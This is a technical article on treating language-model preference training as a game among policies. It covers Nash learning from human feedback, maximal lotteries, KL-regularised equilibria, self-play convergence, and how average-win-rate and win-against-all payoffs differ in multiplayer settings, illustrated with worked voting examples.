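# Aligning language models as a game among many policies: symmetric equilibria and the choice of opponents

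## Alignment as a two-player game of win rates

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and returns another, the response. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the reply a user sees is one draw from that distribution. Researchers call the distribution a *policy* and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training on large collections of text produces a policy that continues text plausibly, but this is quite different from answering questions as people would like. Developers therefore add a further stage, preference training, which mostly uses comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Comparisons are used because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell it out, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and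 colleagues, 2026).

The *judge*, or preference oracle, is whatever does the picking. It can be a pool of annotators, a reward model, or a model that reads both responses and predicts which one annotators would choose. Write $P(y \succ y')$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. The two directions add up to one, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. Now draw one response from policy $\pi$ and one from policy $\pi'$. The *win rate* of $\pi$ over $\pi'$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first:

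$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

The full definition also averages over prompts, but the theory treats each prompt separately, so the examples that follow need only one.

### One score per response

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first converts the comparisons into scores. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper, in which every response has one number $r(y)$ and

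$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. A reward model learns the scores from data, and a second round of training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *anchor*, or reference policy, normally the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of this *KL penalty*. Training needs the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. Without it, optimisation tends to produce badly written responses that the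 reward model scores highly.

Scores can't represent every group's preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, but a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose there are three equal groups of users, and the first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each entry below is the probability that a random user prefers the row to the column.

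| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each user in this example has consistent preferences, but the population's majority preferences form a cycle. If Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, all three scores are equal by symmetry, so the model predicts a win rate of 1/2 where the true rate is 2/3. Halpern and colleagues explain that, more generally, with plenty of data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against the responses in the training comparisons. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

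Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested such a cycle. They asked a small model (Gemma 2, with two billion parameters) for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from an invented population. After RLHF, the model answered green every time. The population did not favour green, but green happened to receive slightly more reward, and training amplified that difference.

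It is not very clear how often real judges produce cycles. Several papers in this field rely on two old psychology studies, May (1954) and Tversky (1969), and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites more recent evidence from human preference data. But a single score can mislead even without a cycle. In another of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' populations, two people out of five rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two, but red collects seven individual wins to blue's six because everybody puts it above green. The RLHF policy almost always answered red. When the experimenters removed green from the options, the same procedure answered blue. This toy task is weak evidence about chat models in use, but it isolates the mechanism by which a response's score depends on what else was in the comparison set.

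### The game and its guarantee

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the score and optimise the win rate itself. A win rate needs an opponent, and they take the worst one possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This defines a game in which one player picks $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, while the other picks $\pi'$ and receives $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. The payoffs sum to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its policy while the other keeps its policy fixed. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a pair exists. Because both players have the same options and the same payoffs, there is always a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which both use the same policy $\pi^*$. The method is called NLHF.

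The guarantee follows in one line. Against itself $\pi^*$ wins exactly half the time, and at equilibrium no rival does better against $\pi^*$ than $\pi^*$ does. So every rival wins at most half the time, which is to say

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

That covers rivals nobody has built yet. It holds on average over draws, and only for the judge that defined the game.

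In the cycle, suppose a policy answers A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. A rival that always answers A beats it with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16(p_B - p_C)$. At equilibrium this cannot exceed 1/2, so $p_B \le p_C$. The same argument for rivals that always answer B or always answer C gives $p_C \le p_A$ and $p_A \le p_B$. Together, these inequalities give $p_B \le p_C \le p_A \le p_B$, so all three probabilities equal 1/3. The uniform policy is therefore the only equilibrium, and it wins exactly half the time against every policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained their colour model with a two-player method, and on the cyclic population the model gave each colour about 33% of the time.

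When there are only two responses and annotators split 60/40 between them, the equilibrium policy always gives the majority's favourite. To see why, suppose a policy gives that response with probability $p$. A rival that always gives it ties when the policy also gives it and wins 60% of the time otherwise, so the rival's win rate is $0.5p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1p$, which exceeds 1/2 unless $p = 1$. The equilibrium would be the same with a 51/49 split. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that counting ties as half a win produces the same game as having annotators choose at random when indifferent. The equilibrium policy never gives the response that the other 40% prefer, though some games with more players avoid this.

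Voting theorists know this solution as a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over alternatives that wins at least half the time against every other distribution. Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. For one prompt, with a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, it is exactly the NLHF equilibrium. The lottery gives all the probability to a response that beats each of the others head to head (a *Condorcet winner*), whereas it spreads the probability over several responses when they beat one another in a cycle. The maximal lottery is unique for almost any table of preferences, though exact ties can produce more than one.

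One advantage of the lottery is that a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly. In a cycle that Munos and colleagues analyze, one group has a share of $1/3 - \epsilon$ and the other two have $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ each. The equilibrium shifts to the probabilities $1/3 + \epsilon/2$, $1/3 + \epsilon/2$ and $1/3 - \epsilon$. The RLHF solution instead gives one response all the probability when $\epsilon$ is slightly positive and another when it is slightly negative.

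Halpern and colleagues also give a welfare argument for the game, which they take from Gölz and colleagues. Suppose each user has private utilities and chooses between responses by a Bradley-Terry rule with sharpness $\eta$, and a training method gets only one comparison from each user. The method may then learn a policy whose average utility is lower than the best achievable by some factor. For the maximal lottery, the worst-case factor is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large, and no method with the same information can do better. For Bradley-Terry rewards without a penalty, it is at least about $\eta$ and may grow as fast as $\eta^2$. This seems a stronger reason than cycles to prefer the game, since it applies whether or not the population's preferences contain cycles.

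### Staying near the anchor

In practice most methods keep the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues charge both players for leaving the anchor:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive its form. Hold the opponent $\pi'$ fixed. Each response then has a fixed value, its win rate $P(y \succ \pi')$, and the player faces the RLHF problem again with that win rate in place of the reward. The solution is the *best response* to $\pi'$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y \succ \pi')/\tau)$. At the symmetric equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so

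$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)}{\tau}\right)$$

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so training has to find the solution step by step. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, call this solution the fixed point that "every NLHF algorithm is chasing". That is a slight overstatement, since some recent algorithms instead seek the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

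The two targets can differ a lot. In the 60/40 example, the majority response has a win rate 0.1 higher than the minority response against any opponent, so the equilibrium odds are the anchor's odds times $e^{0.1/\tau}$. With an even anchor, the majority response gets 73% of the probability at $\tau = 0.1$ and more than 99% at $\tau = 0.02$. In the cycle, the equilibrium stays uniform at any $\tau$ if the anchor is uniform, but a lopsided anchor makes it lopsided too.

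The penalty also weakens the guarantee. A rival that always gives the majority response beats the 73% policy 52.7% of the time. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, make this their main complaint against earlier algorithms. Something does survive. Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives

$$P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

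so the floor of one half still holds against any rival that stays at least as close to the anchor as $\pi^*_\tau$ does. Only rivals that have wandered further off can beat it.

The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the highest win rate any rival can get against the policy, minus the lowest win rate the policy can get against any rival.

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi''} P(\pi \succ \pi'')$$

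The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that it equals twice the margin over 1/2 of the best single response. A policy that always answers A in the cycle loses to C two times in three, so its gap is 1/3. The 73% policy has a gap of about 0.054, but its gap is zero in the regularised game, where $P_\tau$ replaces $P$. A small reported gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which game it was computed for. The gap can't be computed for a real language model, because that would require searching over every possible rival, so experiments use win rates against a short list of other models instead.

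### Self-play

Because the game is symmetric, a single model can play both sides, which avoids training two models and using about twice the memory. In a round of *self-play*, the current model produces pairs of responses, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and training shifts probability towards the winners. The next round starts from the updated model.

The size of the shift matters a good deal. The greedy choice is to jump straight to the best response. In the cycle with no penalty, a model that always answers A would jump to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, for ever. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), warn against this instability and add a second KL term that holds each new policy near the previous one. Their update is

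$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_t)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is now a training setting, unrelated to the sharpness above, and a larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. The new policy is a blend of the anchor and the current policy, tilted towards responses that beat the current policy. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ gives back the fixed point of the regularised game. Zhang and colleagues also found a loss function whose minimum is this update and which needs only the judge's verdicts on sampled pairs, so nobody has to estimate $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ response by response.

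Without the anchor, small steps alone do not make the policy converge to the equilibrium. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), describe how the policy circles the equilibrium under the plain version of this update, while the average of all the policies produced during training converges to it.

### Average and last iterates in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent work on two-player methods is organised around that difference. A guarantee for the *last iterate* applies to the final model, whereas one for the *average iterate* applies to the mixture of all the policies from training, and using that mixture means storing and running every checkpoint. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods this way, placing the self-play methods SPO and SPPO in the average-iterate group and most of the newer methods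 in the last-iterate group.

INPO's last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, assuming the policy never moves too far from the anchor. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified this assumption. MPO reaches the equilibrium of the original game by periodically replacing the anchor with the current policy, so that the penalty always pulls towards a better policy than before. EGPO computes a trial step, evaluates win rates against the trial policy and then takes the real step. It converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium and, with a suitably small penalty, more slowly to the original one. COMAL also moves its anchor, and Liu and colleagues prove that it converges even when it solves each regularised game only approximately.

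Liu and colleagues tested the last of these on a three-response cycle with preferences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium. SPPO and iterative versions of two common methods, DPO and IPO, spiralled away from it, and INPO settled at a point with a constant gap. When they then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COMAL won at least 60% of comparisons against each of seven alternatives, including the starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B, its lowest win rate was about 57%. The same mixture of two reward models served as judge in training and testing, which is the right way to check a claim about a game but doesn't show which responses people would prefer.

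COMAL's convergence proof assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the starting model could produce. Chen and colleagues assume much the same for their own method, which has no penalty and still converges exponentially fast after an initial phase. The cycle meets this condition, but the 60/40 example does not, because its only equilibrium never gives the minority response. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so for real models the condition requires an equilibrium that occasionally outputs gibberish. The methods may well work without it, but that would have to be shown by experiment.

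Most of these analyses also assume that the win rates are already known. EGPO's analysis allows for noisy estimates, but in training even those come from querying a judge, which costs money. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as a coverage problem and argues that sampling informative responses is not enough, because some badly learned parts of the game show up only against particular opponents. A model that plays only against its current self may never face those opponents.

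## Two ways to score a policy against several rivals

One remedy is to train against several opponents at once. According to the survey by Cai and colleagues, most game-theoretic work on alignment still uses two players. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the two-player setup is too narrow because real preference data mix annotators, criteria and reward models. They add that a policy trained against one opponent at a time tends to oscillate and explore little.

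With one opponent, the win rate is the natural payoff. With two or more, there are at least two candidates: the average of the separate win rates and the probability of beating every opponent at once. These can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

### The two payoffs

Suppose $n$ players choose policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and each draws one response to the same prompt. In the *average-win-rate game*, player $i$ receives the mean of its pairwise win rates:

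$$u_i^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j)$$

In the *win-against-all game* there are $k+1$ players, so each faces $k$ rivals. Player $i$ receives the probability that the judge prefers its response to all $k$ rival responses:

$$u_i^{\text{all}} = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_1, \dots, y_{k+1} \sim \pi_{k+1}}\Big[P\big(y_i \succ \{y_j\}_{j \ne i}\big)\Big]$$

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, designed the win-against-all game for the case where a model offers a user $k$ responses and the user takes the best one. The payoff is the rate at which a single response from outside that set would beat all $k$.

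With one rival, both formulas reduce to $P(\pi_i \succ \pi_j)$, the NLHF payoff, but they differ once there are two. The average payoff equals the win rate against a rival picked at random, so the judge never needs to compare more than two responses. For the win-against-all payoff, the judge must compare the whole group of responses together. This payoff is never higher than the average payoff, because a response that beats all the rivals also beats each one.

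### When the incentive reverses

In the 60/40 example, 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. Suppose a third player now faces two rivals that always answer A. If it also answers A, it ties with both, so its average win rate is 0.50. If it answers B, it beats each rival among the 40% of users who prefer B, so its average is 0.40. A is therefore the better answer under the average rule.

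Under the win-against-all rule, B still scores 0.40, because a user who prefers B to one copy of A also prefers it to the other. Answering A produces three identical responses. If the players split the tie evenly, each gets 1/3, so B is now the better answer.

| Third player's answer | Average win rate | Win-against-all, ties split evenly | Win-against-all, ties count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
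| **A** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column exaggerates the contrast, since A would also score zero on the average rule if ties counted as losses. The two middle columns give the fair comparison, and they also show the reversal. The reversal grows with the number of rivals. Against $k$ rivals who all answer A, another A scores $1/(k+1)$ on the win-against-all rule, while B scores the share of users who prefer it. With nine rivals, B is the better answer if more than 10% of users prefer it. On the average rule, the threshold is 50% for any number of rivals.

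This is because B's two wins come from the same users. If B's comparisons with the two copies of A were independent, it would beat both only 16% of the time. The win-against-all payoff therefore depends on how the comparisons are correlated within each user, so it can't be calculated from pairwise win rates alone. For example, suppose a mixed population is spread equally over all six possible rankings of three responses, while in a polarised population half the users rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise win rate is 1/2 in both populations, so the average rule gives every response 1/2. But a player who answers B against rivals answering A and C wins with a third of the users in the mixed population and with nobody in the polarised one, where B is everyone's second choice.

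A developer can estimate the average payoff from ordinary pairwise comparisons. The win-against-all payoff is harder to estimate, because the developer has to either ask people to pick the best of several responses or assume a model of how pairwise preferences extend to groups.

### Ties

The rule for ties needs care because the win-against-all game penalises identical responses. The average rule can give each side half a point for a tie, as NLHF does. Experimenters often score ties this way. For example, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports an expected win rate equal to wins plus half of draws. A language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the pair counts as a draw if the two verdicts disagree, so a draw can involve two quite different texts.

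The natural extension to a group is to pick the winner at random among the top responses. Cai and Zheng use this rule in part of their analysis. In their main treatment of users with fixed rankings, however, a tie counts as a win for the group of $k$ responses, and the single response gets nothing. This makes sense for their application, since a user who is already offered A gains nothing from another copy.

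Cai and Zheng write that their game coincides with NLHF when there is one rival. This is true if ties cannot occur or count as half a win, but not quite true if rankings are fixed and ties count as losses. In the 60/40 example, two players who both answer A earn 0 each, and either could earn 0.40 by switching to B, whereas in NLHF neither would gain by switching.

### Plackett-Luce: from pairs to groups

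The usual model for comparing one response with a group is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry. Every response has a score $r(y)$ and hence a weight $w(y) = e^{r(y)}$, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total weight:

$$P\big(y_i \succ \{y_j\}_{j \ne i}\big) = \frac{w(y_i)}{w(y_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w(y_j)}$$

With one rival, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If three responses have weights 3, 1 and 1, the first wins the group comparison with probability $3/5 = 0.60$. It beats either rival alone with probability $3/4$, so its mean pairwise win rate is 0.75. Each of the others has a group probability of 0.20 and a mean pairwise win rate of 0.375. The group probabilities add up to one because exactly one response comes first.

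The model works as if the user adds random noise to each response's score and picks the response with the highest total. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, for the formula to hold exactly. Every copy of a response gets its own noise, so two copies of A have two chances at the highest total. Cai and Zheng point out that if A and B are equally good, the pair {A, A} beats B two times in three. For users with fixed rankings, the second copy adds nothing and the pair wins half the time.

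This changes the 60/40 example. Suppose all users are alike and each prefers A with probability 0.6, which corresponds to weights of 3 for A and 2 for B. Against two rivals that answer A, B now scores $2/(2+3+3) = 0.25$ and another A scores 1/3. The incentive no longer reverses, although the pairwise win rates are unchanged. So the reversal requires lasting disagreement between users, and random noise in each user's choices doesn't produce it.

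More generally, when a single set of scores describes everyone, both rules rank responses in order of score, whoever the rivals are, though the size of the gap between two responses can differ. Cai and Zheng allow *mixtures* of Plackett-Luce models, in which each type of user has its own scores, and the two rules can then rank responses differently.

### Which rule MNPO uses

Wu and colleagues use both notions without remarking on the difference. They introduce their game in prose as one where each policy maximises its "average preference probability against all other policies", which is the average rule. They then present the Plackett-Luce model and define a judge that compares one response with a whole group. Their formal objective (their equation 7) is

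$$J\big(\pi_i, \{\pi_j\}_{j \ne i}\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P\big(y_i \succ \{y_j\}_{j \ne i}\big)\Big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Apart from the KL penalty, this is the win-against-all payoff. But the update from which they derive their training method (their equation 10) is

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} P\big(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

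The first factor is a geometric mean of the rivals' probabilities for $y$. The exponential raises the probability of responses with a high average win rate. Here, a larger $\eta$ means a larger step. An update for the stated objective would put the probability of beating the whole group in the exponent, instead of the average win rate.

For two players, the two exponents are the same. For three players with the weights above, suppose the rivals give the two responses of weight 1. The strong response then has a payoff of 0.60 in the objective and 0.75 in the update. Training depends on its lead over the alternatives. A weight-1 response would earn 1/3 in the objective and 0.50 in the update, so the leads are 0.27 and 0.25. The mismatch barely matters here, but it can matter a great deal when users disagree. In the 60/40 example with fixed rankings, when both rivals answer A, the averaged update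 moves a player away from B, even though the stated objective is higher for B. Wu and colleagues present their framework as a way to handle diverse and cyclic preferences, which are the kind for which the two rules can favor different responses.

A change between versions doesn't explain the mismatch, because the revision of 7 January 2026 contains the prose description, the group objective and the averaged update. Wu and colleagues first posted the paper on 27 September 2025 and also published it at ICLR 2026.

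Cai and Zheng, in a text dated 24 November 2026, read MNPO as the average-win-rate game and call its objective very different from their own. Their reading conflicts with the displayed objective but fits the prose, the update and the training procedure. Training relies on judged pairs, as in two-player self-play, so no judge ever compares one response with a group. The average rule therefore seems the better description of what MNPO trains, although MNPO's loss departs from this update in other ways.

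### Symmetric games and their equilibria

A game is *symmetric* if all players have the same options and the payoff for using a policy depends only on the rivals' policies, not on which player uses which. Both scoring rules give symmetric games if every player has the same judge, anchor and KL penalty. A variant of MNPO gives each player its own judge. This breaks the symmetry, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the variant lacks their equilibrium guarantees.

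In the two-player game, von Neumann's minimax theorem guaranteed an equilibrium. That theorem doesn't cover three or more players, but a symmetric equilibrium still exists in both games. The case of two responses, A and B, shows why. Suppose every player gives A with the same probability $p$, and let $D(p)$ be how much more one player would score by answering A than by answering B. If $D(1) \ge 0$, A is at least as good as B when everyone else answers A, so everyone answering A is an equilibrium. Likewise, if $D(0) \le 0$, everyone answering B is an equilibrium. Otherwise $D$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and since it is continuous, it is zero somewhere in between. At that point A and B score the same, so no player can gain by changing policy.

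With three players and evenly split ties, the 60/40 example falls under the last case on the win-against-all rule. When the rivals always answer A, A scores 1/3 and B scores 0.40, so $D(1)$ is about $-0.07$. When they always answer B, A scores 0.60 and B scores 1/3, so $D(0)$ is about $0.27$. Because $D$ changes sign, some symmetric equilibrium must give both responses with positive probability. On the average rule, A scores higher than B for every $p$, as in the two-player game.

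With more responses, the argument needs a fixed-point theorem. It starts with a policy that all players share. One player takes a small step in the direction that raises its payoff against $k$ copies of that policy. If the step leaves the set of valid probability distributions, the player moves to the nearest point in the set. This procedure is a continuous map from policies to policies, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one policy unchanged. Cai and Zheng prove that every fixed point is a symmetric equilibrium of their game. A player's payoff is linear in its own policy, so if no small step helps, no large one does either.

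The KL penalty simplifies the argument. The best response is then unique and has the same form as in the two-player game, with the new payoff replacing the win rate. It changes continuously with the rivals' policies, so Brouwer's theorem applies directly.

None of this rules out other equilibria in which the players use different policies. Wu and colleagues state that treating the players symmetrically ensures that all policies coincide at equilibrium, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. The equilibrium would also have to be unique, because swapping two players' different policies in an asymmetric equilibrium would produce another equilibrium. The regularised two-player game has a unique equilibrium, but a game with more players may not.

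Cai and Zheng give a counterexample with three players and two responses, A and B, where every user prefers A. If two players answer A and the third answers B, all three score 0 when ties count as losses, and no player can improve its score by switching alone. The example depends on this tie rule. If ties were split evenly, the third player would switch to A and score 1/3.

The 60/40 population gives an example that holds under either rule. Two players again answer A and one answers B. With ties split evenly, the two A players share the 60% who prefer A and earn 0.30 each, while the B player earns 0.40. An A player who switched to B would share the 40% and earn 0.20, and the B player would earn 1/3 by switching to A. Every player would earn less by switching, so a small enough KL penalty wouldn't remove this equilibrium either, provided that the anchor gives both responses some probability.

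Self-play with a single model cannot reach such a division of labour, because all the players share one set of weights. If it converges, it must converge to a symmetric equilibrium. Separate models trained against one another could instead end up specialising in different groups of users.

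## Equilibria when the score is the average win rate

Under the average rule, separate models have almost no room to specialise. When all players have the same judge, the game has the same solution with three or thirty players as with two. Cai and Zheng state part of this result in a short remark that the NLHF policy is a symmetric equilibrium of the average-win-rate game. The rest follows from the definitions. The derivation starts without the KL penalty and adds it later.

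### When all players use the same policy

Let $\pi^*$ be an NLHF policy, which no rival beats more than half the time. If all $n$ players use it, each ties with every rival and earns 1/2. Now suppose one player switches to another policy $\pi$ while the others stay. It faces $n-1$ copies of $\pi^*$, so all the win rates in its average are equal:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} P(\pi \succ \pi^*) = P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \le \tfrac12$$

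The inequality is the guarantee from the two-player game. The player can't gain by switching, so everyone using $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose that everyone uses some policy $\pi$ and nobody can gain by switching. Identical policies tie, so each player again scores 1/2. A player that switched to $\pi'$ would score $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, so this win rate can't exceed 1/2 for any $\pi'$. This makes $\pi$ a maximal lottery by definition, and therefore an NLHF policy. The symmetric equilibria are thus exactly the NLHF policies, for every $n$. In the 60/40 example, a hundred players would all answer A.

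The measure of distance from equilibrium hardly changes either. Wu and colleagues define a multiplayer duality gap as the most a player could gain by switching policies while its rivals stay fixed. If the rivals are copies of the player's own policy $\pi$, this gap is the highest win rate any policy gets against $\pi$, minus 1/2. That is half the two-player gap, regardless of the number of rivals.

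### When players use different policies

In the win-against-all game, players could settle on different policies and divide the users among themselves. When the score is the average win rate, two facts about the payoffs nearly rule this out.

The payoffs always add up to $n/2$, because the two win rates within any pair of players add up to one, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the average divides each win rate by $n-1$. Every player can also secure at least 1/2 by using $\pi^*$, whatever its rivals do, so every player earns at least 1/2 at an equilibrium. Since the total is $n/2$, each earns exactly 1/2.

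Now consider the rivals of player $i$. Under the average rule, they amount to one opponent that uses the mixture of their policies:

$$\bar\pi_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\pi_j$$

Player $i$ earns 1/2 and can't do better, so no policy beats the rivals' mixture more than half the time, which makes that mixture a maximal lottery. Conversely, if every player's rivals mix to a maximal lottery, nobody can earn more than 1/2, and because the total is fixed, everyone earns exactly 1/2.

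Suppose the maximal lottery $\pi^*$ is unique, as it is for almost any table of preferences. Then the policies of all players except player 1 average to $\pi^*$, and so do the policies of all players except player 2. These two groups differ only in that one includes player 2 and the other includes player 1, so these two players must have the same policy. The same argument applies to every pair of players, so all of them use $\pi^*$.

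In the three-way cycle with win rates of 2/3, three players are not in equilibrium if one always answers A, another B and the third C. Their policies average to the uniform lottery, and each player earns 1/2 because it beats one rival two times in three and loses to the other as often. But the player that answers A faces only B and C. If it switched to B, it would tie with the rival that answers B and win 2/3 of the time against the one that answers C, for an average of 7/12. As in the two-player game, only a uniform opponent gives a player no way to win more than half the time. In equilibrium, every pair of players must therefore average to the uniform lottery, which requires each player to be uniform.

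### The exception: exact ties

If two responses tie exactly, there can be more than one maximal lottery, and players can then use different policies at equilibrium. For example, if there are only two responses and users split 50/50 between them, every policy earns 1/2 against every other, so any combination of policies is an equilibrium.

That case is harmless, but others are less so. Suppose A and B tie, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The maximal lotteries are the mixtures of A and B that give A at most two thirds of the probability. Always answering A is not one of them, because C beats it. Yet there is a three-player equilibrium in which one player always answers A and the other two always answer B:

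- The player that answers A ties with both rivals and earns 0.50. If it switched to C, it would earn 0.30.
- Each player that answers B also earns 0.50. If it switched to C, it would beat A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, for an average of 0.45.

At equilibrium, then, one of the three models uses a policy that loses 60% of its comparisons to a simple alternative. This cannot happen in the two-player game, because each player's only opponent would switch to C. Here the other two models don't switch to exploit A, because each would lose more against the other than it would gain against A.

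This probably matters little for language models, because exact ties between responses of different content should be rare. Ties are common between trivial variants of one response, such as two texts that differ only in a line break, but players who split probability differently between such variants still give equivalent answers. If the judge treats the variants alike, we can merge them and apply the uniqueness argument to the merged responses.

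Near-ties are more of a concern, since training only reaches an approximate equilibrium. If A beats B 49% of the time instead of 50%, the same arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, but no player can gain more than one percentage point by switching, so a training run could easily stop there. The mixture of all the players' policies still has a guarantee. If no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching, then no policy beats that mixture with probability above $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, for any $n$. But a developer who trains several models and releases only one doesn't automatically get this guarantee.

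### Zero-sum polymatrix games

Game theorists have studied games of this type, called *polymatrix games*, since the 1980s. Each player picks one strategy, uses it in a separate two-player game against each of its neighbours in a network, and receives the sum of its payoffs. A polymatrix game is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to zero, which is true of the average-win-rate game once we subtract 1/2 from every win rate. In this game, every player is everyone else's neighbour, and each pair plays the NLHF game with payoffs multiplied by $1/(n-1)$.

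Pairwise payoffs make equilibria in this class easier to find than in general zero-sum games with three or more players. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who absorbs the difference, so finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is as hard as finding one of a general two-player game, for which no efficient method is known. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, converted a network of zero-sum games into a single two-player game. Each of the two new players represents all the original ones, and a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, played on the side, makes them represent each original player about equally often. Cai and Daskalakis, in *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games*, extended von Neumann's theorem to the whole class. The average-win-rate game needs no such construction, because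 every pair plays the same symmetric game and that game's solution can be reused directly.

Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, found a direct method, a linear program whose optimal solutions are exactly the equilibria. They also asked which other properties of two-player zero-sum games survive, and found that three of them can fail:

- **Players may earn different amounts at different equilibria.** In their example, three players form a chain and the player at one end has only one strategy. At one equilibrium the payoffs are $-1$, 0 and 1, and at another all three are 0. This can't happen in the average-win-rate game, because every player has the option of using $\pi^*$.
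- **An equilibrium strategy may not be the safest one.** The example with A, B and C shows that this can happen under the average rule too. The safest policies secure 1/2 against any rivals, whereas always answering A secures only 0.40.
- **Players may not be able to mix strategies from different equilibria.** In the same example, any one of the three players can be the one that answers A. If two of them do so at once, the third gains by switching to C.

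The last two failures need exact ties here, because otherwise the equilibrium is unique.

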